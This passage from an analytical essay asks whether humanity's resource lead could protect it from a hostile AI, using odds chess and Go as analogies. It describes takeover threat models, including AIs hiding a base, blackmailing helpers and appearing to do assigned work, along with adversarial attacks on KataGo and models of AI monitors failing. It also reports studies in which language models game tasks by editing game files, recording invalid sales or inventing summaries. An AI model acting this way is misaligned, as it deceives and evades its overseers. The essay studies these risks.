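With standard search, Leela did best at 800 positions and got worse when it searched further. The odds bots had therefore been limited to searching about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Search-contempt removed the need for these limits because searching further no longer made Leela play worse.

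If we treat the percentages as match scores, the new method at 20,000 positions is about 365 rating points better than the old one at its best. Joshi puts the gain against people online at about 150 points, which would turn an even match into a 70–30 one. The smaller figure is the better guide to how well the method works against humans, who vary more than a single test opponent and can adapt.

Relying on the opponent's mistakes can lead the stronger player to blunder. In Restrepo's thread, Kaufman explains that the queen-odds bot froze its predictions of the human's replies after 40 visits, roughly the level of a fair opponent. He thinks this is why it sometimes made one-move blunders, playing moves that worked only if the human missed the reply. The developers later divided the search between ordinary visits, which catch most of these blunders, and visits that use the frozen replies. One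 of them wrote in Kaufman's thread in December 2025 that the search still eventually refutes its own tricks and stops trying them.

### How the bots play, and how people beat them

When Leela is far behind, it avoids exchanges even if it has to retreat a well-placed piece. It aims for blocked positions in which the human can't easily make progress without giving material back, and for pawn structures that few people have studied. At queen odds it may start the game by pushing the pawn in front of its king's knight two squares, a move that would look accidental from any other player. At knight odds it plays much more normally because its disadvantage is smaller. Its style also depends on which pieces it has left. Leela Chess Zero notes that the bot takes more risks to win when it has given up two knights and kept its queen than when it has given a queen for a knight.

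The weaker player can also lose the advantage in the endgame. One player in Kaufman's thread, who had played about 1,400 games against the queen-odds bot and won around a fifth of them, kept falling for stalemate tricks in completely won endgames. Stalemate is a draw, which is an excellent result for the side that started without a queen. The player eventually learned to watch for these tricks.

People have worked out a fairly consistent defence, which the blogger and Candidate Master ArnieChipmunk describes in *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*. Several members of a Dutch club, most of them rated 2200 or higher, took turns against the queen-odds bot and lost game after game. They did better once they kept the position simple and open, avoided weakening their king and exchanged pieces whenever possible. Each exchange increases the human's proportional lead in material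 and removes a piece that Leela could use to create problems. In terms of the toy example, simplifying reduces both the number of traps and the chance of falling into each one.

Keeping the position open and exchanging pieces is hard against Leela, which plays to prevent both. Nakamura complained during his knight-odds match that he couldn't avoid closed positions and that exchanging pieces was incredibly difficult.

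ArnieChipmunk won with Black at knight odds by another route. Leela often chose the same opening, and one line of it led to an endgame in which ArnieChipmunk gave the extra piece back for a pawn and was still winning in theory. Leela kept defending with the same plan, which wasn't the best one according to Stockfish. ArnieChipmunk resigned most games within a few moves, waited for that opening to come up again, and improved a little each time. ArnieChipmunk's win came after almost a thousand games, with a total score of barely 1 per cent.

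This is an example of the rock-paper-scissors problem. Leela's moves relied on its opponent making mistakes, and a patient opponent learned those moves and prepared for them. But doing so required the opponent to be able to lose hundreds of games without consequence and start again from the same position.

### The attacks on KataGo

In chess the odds bots exploit human weaknesses. Research on Go has shown that an opponent can also exploit a strong program's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves instead of assuming good replies. Training the attacking program took less than 14 per cent of the computing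 power used to train KataGo.

The team's first attacker tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early and losing on the scoring rules. The team blocked that trick and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring before KataGo reacted to the danger. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any human, the attacker still won 72 per cent.

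Yet the attacker was bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. So a novice could beat the attacker, the attacker could beat KataGo, and KataGo could beat the best professionals. Elo ratings rank players on a single scale, which doesn't work for the novice, the attacker and KataGo.

People can use the trick without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page of results from the same team, reports that the Go expert Kellin Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest bot then available on a popular Go server. Pelrine, who was weaker than the bot at ordinary Go, also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap. With nine extra stones, a top professional would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

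In response, KataGo's developer began adding positions of this kind to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The retrained KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker. But training the attacker further, with 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence, raised its win rate from zero to 92 per cent. Another version of the attacker won 56 per cent of games against a still newer KataGo from May 2024, even though KataGo was searching 65,536 positions per move.

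For their second defence, the researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair, after which it could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. The final attacker still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained attacker, using less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing power, won 81 per cent when KataGo searched 512. To test whether KataGo's design caused the weakness, the researchers also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, and found that it had the same weakness.

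The defences stopped the old attacks, and new ones generally worked less well when the program searched further. But most of the reliable new attacks still used rings of stones, a danger that amateurs learn to handle easily. The program was much more skilled than any human, but neither that skill nor training aimed directly at this weakness removed it.

The attack on KataGo gives some support to the hope that people could beat a more intelligent AI, even without a head start in material. But the conditions were favourable. The attackers could query a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, the copy didn't change while they practised, and losing a game did them no harm. People who still had a copy of a hostile AI might be able to search it for weaknesses in the same way, but this would be much harder if they had no copy or if the AI kept changing.

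Either side can use the search method from the KataGo attack. In 2025 one of the odds-bot developers suggested adapting it to make Leela better at setting traps for people.

### What a break-even handicap measures

When Leela scores half the points at rook odds, skill can overcome at least a rook against opponents of that strength at that speed, and greater skill might overcome more. A measured break-even handicap is therefore a lower bound on what skill can overcome. Leela's break-even handicap has risen a long way since early 2024, although the rules and the level of human play have hardly changed.

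Joshi found that, with standard search, increasing the number of positions searched from 800 to 20,000 makes Leela stronger at ordinary chess but weaker at queen odds. How large a handicap a player can give therefore depends on how well it can predict the opponent's mistakes, as well as on its strength in even games. So titotal's wins against Stockfish don't show how large a lead would be safe against an equally strong player that understood people better.

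This does not affect the handicap argument's existence claim, since some positions are won by force, but it makes the location claim harder to support. A margin that looks safe against one AI may not be safe against another that is no more intelligent in general but models human error better. The lower bound also assumes opponents no better prepared than those in the test. Xiong and ArnieChipmunk both improved with practice, so a program's break-even handicap can shrink as people get used to playing it.

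A defender of the argument can reply that Leela's gains required hundreds of thousands of generated games for each network, opponents modelled on many millions of human games, and nearly two years of adjustments between the first contempt settings and search-contempt. All of those games had the same rules and starting positions as the matches that followed. An AI in a first real conflict with humanity would have no record of earlier conflicts of that kind to learn from, and it might not get another chance after its first serious failure.

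This is a good reason not to treat the rise in chess handicaps as a forecast, but a weaker reason for confidence, because the bots didn't need to practise against each new person. Players who had never faced Leela lost to it straight away, since it had learned the mistakes that people in general make. An AI could learn a good deal about human error from ordinary life, without a war to study. How much of that would carry over depends on whether people facing a hostile AI would make familiar kinds of mistakes, which we can't learn from chess.

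## Are humanity's advantages fixed, like pieces on a board?

Most of humanity's advantages over an AI can pass to the AI, whereas in chess Black can't recruit, buy, copy or hack into White's queen. These differences mostly favour the AI. However, AI systems run on electricity and hardware that people supply, which gives people an advantage White doesn't have, since Black's pieces can move without anything from White.

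Shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, is a closer match in one respect, because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Suppose humanity has 90 units of some resource and a hostile AI has 10, a lead of nine to one. If the AI destroys 20 of humanity's units, the lead falls to seven to one. If it builds 20 units of its own, the lead falls to three to one. If it takes over 20 of humanity's units, the lead falls to about 2.3 to one.

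Adding 20 units to humanity's side would raise its lead only to 11 to 1, while cutting off half of the AI's supply would raise it to 18 to 1. Real resources can't all be measured in a single unit, but in any contest this uneven, the ratio depends mainly on what the smaller side can acquire and lose.

### What humanity has

The table lists humanity's main advantages and the ways in which each could stop being one.

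| Advantage | Could it change hands? | Could the AI build its own? | Could it work against its owners? | Could it become useless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | People may help the AI for pay, under threat or without knowing | Yes, by running more copies of itself | An insider can let an attacker in | Labour loses its value if machines do the work more cheaply |
| Money | Yes, by payment or theft | Yes, by earning it | It can pay for the AI's servers | Banks can freeze it, and it buys nothing if trade stops |
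| Physical production | Yes, through purchase or rental | Only slowly | Factories can turn out robots with hidden back doors | It stops without power and parts |
| Weapons | Yes, if software controls them | With factories and time | Yes, if someone hijacks them | Newer weapons can outclass them |
| Electricity and computing hardware | Yes, through rental or hacking | Only with power plants and chip factories | The AI itself runs on them | An off switch is useless once the AI runs elsewhere |
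| Legal authority | Officials can delegate decisions to AI systems | No, but it can act through companies that people own | Property law can protect the AI's servers | Laws mean little if nobody can enforce them |

Some of these changes are much easier than others. Money can move in seconds, while a chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build and equip. An AI would probably do better to rent or take over existing factories than to build new ones.

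titotal's version of the handicap argument relies heavily on people's control of electricity and hardware. But an off switch is only an advantage if people know which machines the AI is running on and are willing to turn them off. The more a country's hospitals, banks and factories depend on those machines, the more it costs to use the switch.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the order of events from Binance's own investigation:

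1. In June an engineer on the team that maintained the exchange's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else was on the team.
2. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, heard from a supposed project director at a company that didn't exist. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
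3. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer, together with an internal AI tool, to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves payments. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of one currency, and they then moved on to others.

The FBI blamed a North Korean campaign for the theft, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, and North Korea denied it. Either way, people planned the theft, so it is not an example of an AI turning on its owners. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, pointed out in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that no other step of the attack needed an AI model, and thought the new element was that the victim had one.

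The theft does show how an asset can become a weakness. Binance's tool was presumably useful because it could reach the systems engineers worked on, and that access also made it useful to the thieves. When a company gives its AI tools more access so they can do more work, an intruder can steal more.

It also shows that a transfer isn't always final. By 3 November, five days after the theft, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total. An AI that relied on stolen money would run the same risk, at least while people still ran the exchanges and banks.

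### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could overcome humanity's lead without being smarter than people. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 a company builds the first system that can do roughly anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Using cost estimates by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used to train the system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

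That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines, so their number might soon reach billions.

Karnofsky agrees that unplugging the servers, the obvious response, would make things harder for the AIs, but he doesn't find that very comforting. The AIs would need at least one safe base, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into buying property and renting servers for them, and the authorities would find the base hard to detect because it would officially belong to those people. Or the AIs might keep using a company's servers while appearing to do their assigned work.

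From such a base, the AIs could make money, develop weapons and recruit more helpers. Once the AIs had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate today to attack some fairly small countries. If the AIs already operated many military drones, they might be able to defend territory from the start.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate with one another, and he leaves the reasons for another essay. Without coordination, hundreds of millions of copies would not form a single side.

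The argument concerns the size of humanity's lead, not how large a lead skill can overcome. An AI that played no better than its opponent could still win if it no longer faced a handicap. But nearly all of the AI copies Karnofsky describes would start out on machines people own, doing jobs people gave them. They would count among humanity's resources until they changed sides, so the argument fits shogi, where captured pieces change sides, much better than chess.

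### How quickly numbers could become power

Critics of such scenarios doubt that a large population of AIs could quickly turn its numbers into military power. The number of academic articles published annually has grown more than a hundredfold over roughly seventy years, but scientific and economic progress has not clearly accelerated. Researchers in many fields have to wait for instruments, materials and experimental results. A Go program can improve by playing millions of games against itself, but a scientist can't find out how a new drug behaves in the body without testing it.

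Building things takes time as well. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI designing an unprecedented weapon would also need test sites, specialised equipment and people with practical experience, and would have to keep the project secret or defend it.

The critics also doubt that an AI could recruit a large following. Successful leaders have relied on personal presence and a record of achievement, which an AI communicating by text or video might struggle to match. Bribery is a weaker tool, because governments can freeze accounts. Governments could also blockade any territory the AI held openly.

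These objections work well against stories in which an AI invents and builds a decisive weapon within weeks. They work less well against the slower version of Karnofsky's scenario, in which people build the data centres, robots and drones because it is profitable, and the AI takes them over later. The comparison with academic publishing is also limited, because AIs could share results much faster than human researchers do, and because costs in many industries have fallen fairly predictably with investment.

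An AI might not need to recruit devoted followers. The Binance thieves got what they needed from an engineer who thought he was applying for a job.

### The logistics objection

Even if an AI could defeat humanity, it would need someone to keep its computers running. Power stations need fuel, spare parts and crews. Chips eventually fail, and the factories that make new ones rely on suppliers in many countries. People do most of this work, so an AI that killed or crippled humanity too early would lose its power supply. Supporters of the logistics objection expect electricity grids would fail within days.

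On this view, replacing people is harder than defeating them. The AI would first have to automate mining, manufacturing, transport and repair, or invent technology that made long supply chains unnecessary. Either would probably take a lot of real-world trial and error. Its developers could use that time to watch for signs of hostility, mainly in their own data centres, because a copy that escaped to scattered machines would have much less computing power.

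The main reply is that an AI could survive on salvage. Suppose everyone has died and one human-level AI is left, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots it controls remotely. Solar panels can work for thirty years and chips can last for decades, and abandoned houses and data centres would contain hundreds of millions of useful chips. The robots could collect these, repair each other and gradually build more robots. The AI could eventually make its own chips by methods far simpler than today's, since it wouldn't have to compete on price.

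Supporters of the objection answer that the robots and panels are products of modern industry. With so little power and equipment, they argue, rebuilding could take centuries, if the AI managed it at all. The outcome would depend largely on whether the robots could repair one another without human help or new parts. Nobody has shown that robots can do this in similar conditions.

But the salvage scenario matters only if the AI destroys the economy it depends on. It would usually do better to keep people at work by hiring, deceiving or threatening them, because a running power station is far more useful to it than a ruined one. The logistics objection therefore makes a sudden war of extermination unlikely in the near future, but it doesn't rule out an AI gaining control of companies or governments while people keep the economy running.

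Odds chess has nothing like this dependence. In an equivalent game, Leela's pieces could move only while some of its opponent's pieces stayed on the board, so capturing everything would leave Leela unable to move. The opponent could also threaten to remove those pieces. A threat like that gives people real power over an AI, provided they know it is hostile and can agree to act.

### How the balance moved in 2026

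AI's dependence on people falls as it takes over more of the work. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and concern work on AI itself. In June 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described an internal Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

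By September Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code, according to the company's filing to sell shares to the public, covered in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The filing also put the code contributed per engineer per day at more than 45 times the 2024 average. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since a program can produce more code without achieving more.

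Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure the research more directly. According to a Chinese news report on the results, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

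Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude itself rated how far AI had automated each kind of task. Outside checks are limited. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

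These figures show one kind of dependence shrinking quickly at one company. They cover work done at a computer, so they are weak evidence of how soon robots could maintain a power grid or run a chip factory. The logistics objection rests mainly on that physical work, for which an AI could still need people such as electricians even if it did all of Anthropic's research.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week for further checks, and that people reviewed only the 50 or so with the highest priority. Anthropic's staff still had the authority to stop the AI agents, but they relied on software to identify when to use it.

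### Handing over resources without a fight

An AI may not have to take resources if people hand them over. In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a process called gradual disempowerment. Their central idea, as summarised in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), is that governments, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thinking. Once AI can do the work, this reason for serving people disappears.

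A company might let an AI system choose its suppliers because the system does this better than the purchasing department. Competitors then have to do the same or lose money. After a few years, nobody at any of these companies knows the suppliers well enough to take the job back. Similarly, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies and needs few human soldiers or officials has less to fear from a general strike.

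Each decision may benefit the people who make it, and none requires a misaligned AI that is planning a takeover. People might still own the companies and hold public office but no longer be able to run the companies or the government without the AI. Counting their resources, as chess players count material, would then overstate their power.

The handicap argument depends on a moment when humanity recognises its opponent and starts to use its lead. Gradual disempowerment may never produce that moment, which is a serious problem for the argument. But a slow handover also gives people many chances to notice what is happening and keep some decisions for themselves, if they are willing to accept what they lose by doing so.

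### Adding to humanity's side

People can also add to their resources during the contest, most importantly with AI systems that work for them. A player with an extra rook and a strong engine to consult would almost certainly beat Leela. Odds matches don't allow such help, but a conflict with an AI would have no such rule. If humanity had trustworthy AI systems about as capable as the hostile one, its lead in resources would count for much more, because the gap in skill would largely disappear.

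Companies already use AI defensively. After the theft, Binance announced that it would spend more on using AI to detect attacks. But the theft began with trusted tools that the attackers had tampered with or hijacked, and Karnofsky warns that AIs around the world might coordinate, including the ones people were counting on for help.

Mohseni gives a simple model of when AI monitors can stop misaligned AI systems from spreading. Well-behaved systems leave a share x of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything and so grow faster. Monitors catch a misaligned system with probability q and remove a fraction r of its resources. Misaligned systems spread if r × q is less than x.

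If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, they become less reliable as misaligned systems become more common. Mohseni assumes that the probability of detection falls in proportion, from a starting value of q₀, which gives a tipping point at:

z = 1 − x / (r × q₀)

Here z is the misaligned share of the population. Suppose well-behaved systems leave 20 per cent of their resources to people, and monitors start out catching half of the misaligned systems and removing 80 per cent of what they hold. The tipping point is then z = 50 per cent. Misaligned systems die out below that share and take over above it. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

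### Does being needed keep people powerful?

Some writers hope that people and AI will stay on good terms because each needs the other. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners mutualism. Mohseni argues that human-AI mutualism will not last as AI becomes more capable, unless the AI also cares about people.

The argument uses a model in which people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. It depends on three quantities:

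- h is the share people need in order to be as well off as they were before AI.
- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without people's help. It is 0 if the AI can do nothing without people and 1 if it doesn't need them at all.
- γ is the damage people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources.

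An AI that cares nothing for people will agree to leave them as well off as before only if:

h < (1 − θ) + γ

The first term on the right is what the AI gains from people's cooperation, and the second is what it avoids losing in a conflict. In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, h falls as AI makes resources more productive for people. If it makes them five times as productive, people need only 20 per cent of the resources. They have more than enough leverage if the AI depends on them for 40 per cent of its productivity. If it depends on them for 10 per cent and they can do damage worth 5 per cent, their leverage is only 15 per cent, which is not enough.

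Greater capability doesn't by itself reduce the first term, because it raises the AI's output with and without help in the same proportion. It does reduce the second term unless people's ability to do damage also grows. If the AI's output grows tenfold and the amount people can destroy stays the same, γ falls to a tenth of its former value.

An AI that needs people still may not treat them well. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. For people, this could be less than they had before AI, because they might lose land or energy in the resulting conflict. An AI in a strong bargaining position would give them just enough to keep them working. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another, so control of computer chips, for example, mainly protects whoever holds it.

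Mohseni compares this with the history of working animals. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The animals were as strong as before, but people no longer needed their strength.

The conclusion depends on AI becoming more independent as it becomes more capable, which Mohseni assumes rather than derives from the model. If new tasks for people keep appearing, as some economists expect, AI might continue to depend on people. An AI that needed nothing from people might also leave them alone if it could get what it wanted without taking what they had. Mohseni accepts this but argues that an AI that could always use more resources to pursue its goals would compete with people for land, energy and materials.

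For now, the logistics objection implies that AI has little independence and that people still have considerable leverage. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still depends on people, and keeping the ability to penalise an AI that no longer needs people. People should also find ways to bind AI systems to future terms while they can still halt the development of more independent ones, because any later agreement will reflect the AI's stronger position.

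## Does it matter that real conflict has no fixed rules?

Before a chess game starts, both players know every kind of move either can make. They take turns, they can see the whole board, and nothing that happens away from the board counts. A real conflict has none of these limits. The laws of physics still apply, but there is no list of legal moves, nobody has to wait for a turn, and each side can hide what it is doing.

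An extra queen is valuable in chess because the rules give the opponent no way to win without facing it. In a real conflict, an AI might win by a method that humanity's lead does nothing to prevent, just as a large navy does nothing to stop someone from stealing passwords. People can't allow for a method nobody has thought of when they estimate how large a lead humanity needs. This objection may undermine the location claim, but it doesn't undermine the existence claim, because an AI on a machine without power has no options of any kind.

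### How much there is to choose between

A careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, however intelligent. The first player has nine squares to choose from, but only three really differ (corner, edge and centre). If rotations and reflections count as the same position, the game has fewer than 800 positions, and a player who knows the right reply in each can't get any better.

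In games like chess and Go, more choice allows one player to get further ahead of another. Chess gives the first player 20 possible moves and soon leads to positions that nobody has seen before, so an engine can be more than 2,000 rating points better than a casual player. Go has 361 points where the first stone can go.

Real conflict allows far more choices than any board game, so a more intelligent player might have a larger advantage there than in chess. People persuaded by this think humanity handles real conflict about as well as a small child who has tried chess two or three times plays chess, and an extra queen wouldn't help such a child much.

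But skill matters only if some choices are much better than others and a player can tell which they are in time to use them. A large number of choices isn't enough, since a lottery offers millions of combinations and nobody can choose better than anyone else.

### Turns protect the slower player

A faster chess engine can calculate more before each move, but it gets no extra moves. After moving, it has to wait for its opponent, who can see the threat and always gets to reply.

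Extra moves would be worth a great deal. In a variant called Monster chess, White starts with only a king and four pawns against a full set, but makes two moves each turn. White is behind 39 points to 4 and still has good winning chances, because the king can step next to a piece and capture it before Black can respond.

A real conflict resembles Monster chess when one side can finish several actions before the other notices the first. This happens most easily on computer networks. The Binance thieves emptied five wallets in four minutes. An AI's owner can also pay for more speed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

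Thinking faster helps much less when a plan depends on physical work. If thinking takes up a fraction t of a project's time, and an AI thinks k times as fast as people, it finishes the whole project faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − t) + t / k)

Suppose the AI thinks 1,000 times as fast as people. If thinking takes 90 per cent of a project's time, the project goes about ten times as fast. If thinking takes 25 per cent, the project goes only a third faster, and even faster thinking makes no noticeable difference. This relationship, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, suggests that the loss of turns would hurt people most in hacking and finance, and least in anything that involves building or growing things.

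### Do AI systems leave the intended rules?

Language models that operate computers aren't limited to a game's legal moves the way a Go program is, because they may be able to edit the game's files. AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designers or users intended.

Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, gave three language models a lost position in noughts and crosses. Each model played X, and O was threatening to complete two lines, but X could block only one. The prompt described the game as a set of files and listed the available actions, which included making a move, editing a file and leaving the game. Each model then wrote what it would do.

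OpenAI's o3-mini chose to edit the files in 37.1 per cent of trials, DeepSeek's R1 in 27.5 per cent and OpenAI's older o1 in 17.5 per cent. Most of the edits changed the record of the position, while a few weakened the opponent or altered the program that ran the game.

The models' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions. Without a system prompt, the opening text that gives a model its role, none of them edited anything. When the prompt told a model it was a player whose aim was to win, only o3-mini made edits, in 6 per cent of trials. When the prompt added that the player always finds a creative way to win, the rates rose to 63 per cent for o1, 80 for o3-mini and 81 for R1. (Malmqvist reports an average of 77.3 per cent, slightly above the average of these three figures.) Models told never to consider a losing move usually left the game or played on.

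These were statements of intent about an imaginary game. The text also described the model as creative and listed file editing as an available action, which the model could reasonably have taken as permission. The experiment does show that models can recognise a way of winning outside the game when someone shows it to them. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had found similar behaviour earlier in 2025 when reasoning models played chess against a stronger engine.

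Both experiments used a single artificial game. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used eight settings, five of which did not involve programming. In one, a model working in sales could reach its quota on the last day of the quarter only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty and a loose automatic check would accept an invented summary. In a third, a model sorted a user's email, including a message from a colleague who recommended replacing the model with a better assistant.

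Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it with extra training in reasoning. The extra training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent on programming tasks and 43 per cent on all others.

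Some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, which explains part of the increase. Giving a model more time to reason had a smaller effect. All six models tested this way gamed the tasks more at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

Simple instructions helped. When the researchers allowed models to skip an impossible task, invented answers in the data-entry setting fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, where they fell to 7 per cent. Telling models not to use a particular loophole nearly eliminated the false sales, but worked less well in programming. Developers also can't forbid a loophole by name if they don't know about it, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out.

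The researchers planted these loopholes themselves and made them easy to use so that they could compare strong and weak models. The results are therefore good evidence that models in use by early 2026 would sometimes break the spirit of a task, but weak evidence about how well an AI could find an opening that no human knew of. The objection to handicap games depends on an AI finding such openings as well as breaking the spirit of the task.

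### Does more choice favour the smarter side?

A simple model shows how choice and uncertainty work against each other. Suppose the values of a player's options follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The player examines n of them, estimates the value of each with some error, and takes the one that looks best. On average, the true value of that choice is:

V = M(n) / √(1 + e²)

M(n) is the average value of the best of n options, which is 1.54 for 10 options and 3.24 for 1,000, and e is the typical size of the error in a player's estimates. If both players estimate perfectly, the one who examines 1,000 options does better by 1.70 than the one who examines 10. If e is three times as large as the real differences between options, the gap shrinks to 0.54. If only five options exist, both players examine all of them and the gap disappears, as it does in noughts and crosses.

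Uncertainty therefore makes a wider search less valuable, but still useful. In this example both players make errors of the same size, whereas a more intelligent player would usually make smaller ones, unless the uncertainty comes from facts that neither side can know.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that such uncertainty dominates long-range planning. Advanced weather models easily beat rules of thumb over a few days, but further ahead, small unknowns grow until the best model does no better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect business and politics to work similarly, because both depend so much on people who are hard to predict. They conclude that an AI would have a large advantage as an engineer, whose finished work others can test, but little or none as a chief executive, whose strategy may take years to judge.

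They cite results from Swedish army entrance tests as evidence. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, although the executives earned three times as much. This is weak support because boards choose executives for many qualities, and the differences among Swedish men may be tiny compared with the difference between people and a superintelligence.

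The argument about learning is stronger. AlphaZero could try a move, see the result and return to the same position, which nobody can do in a real conflict. Long plans also give very little feedback to a system that learns only from success. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a ten-step plan succeeds about 60 per cent of the time and a hundred-step plan about 0.6 per cent.

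Barak and Edelman wrote this when GPT-3 was a current model and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had worked mainly in games. Companies have since used reinforcement learning widely to improve reasoning in language models. But much of that training uses mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a computer can check soon after the model produces them. Its success therefore doesn't refute the point about long plans.

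One reader replied to the essay that an AI needs only one brilliant strategy to work, while the essay's argument would have to rule out all of them. That is true, but the AI also has to know in advance which strategy will work. If it can't test its plans, it may choose one that only looks good.

Barak and Edelman also think people would have help, so they see the relevant contest as one between an AI with long-term goals and people using AI tools that carry out limited tasks. They compare a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers. Chess is a discouraging precedent. Teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines playing alone, but Barak and Edelman note that major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended after AlphaZero, presumably because the human had nothing left to add. Their argument depends on engineering being more like chess than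 real-world strategy is.

### Open-ended work in 2026

Recent tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, give some idea of how much open-endedness holds AI back. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, so an AI writing one doesn't have to judge for itself whether each step is valid. Anthropic reports that its latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

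For the opposite case, they cite an experiment in which all three took part. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

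The agents started with ideas close to the original authors' own. They tested the most ambitious ones on small or artificial datasets and dropped them within ten hours. They finished with more than half the budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. When a different model worked on one of the questions, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

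An AI would need this kind of judgement to plan a long conflict without a score to guide it. But the sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models now do much better than it on commercial work.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on that kind of work, using 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

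| Model | Success rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | mid-2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | mid-2026 |
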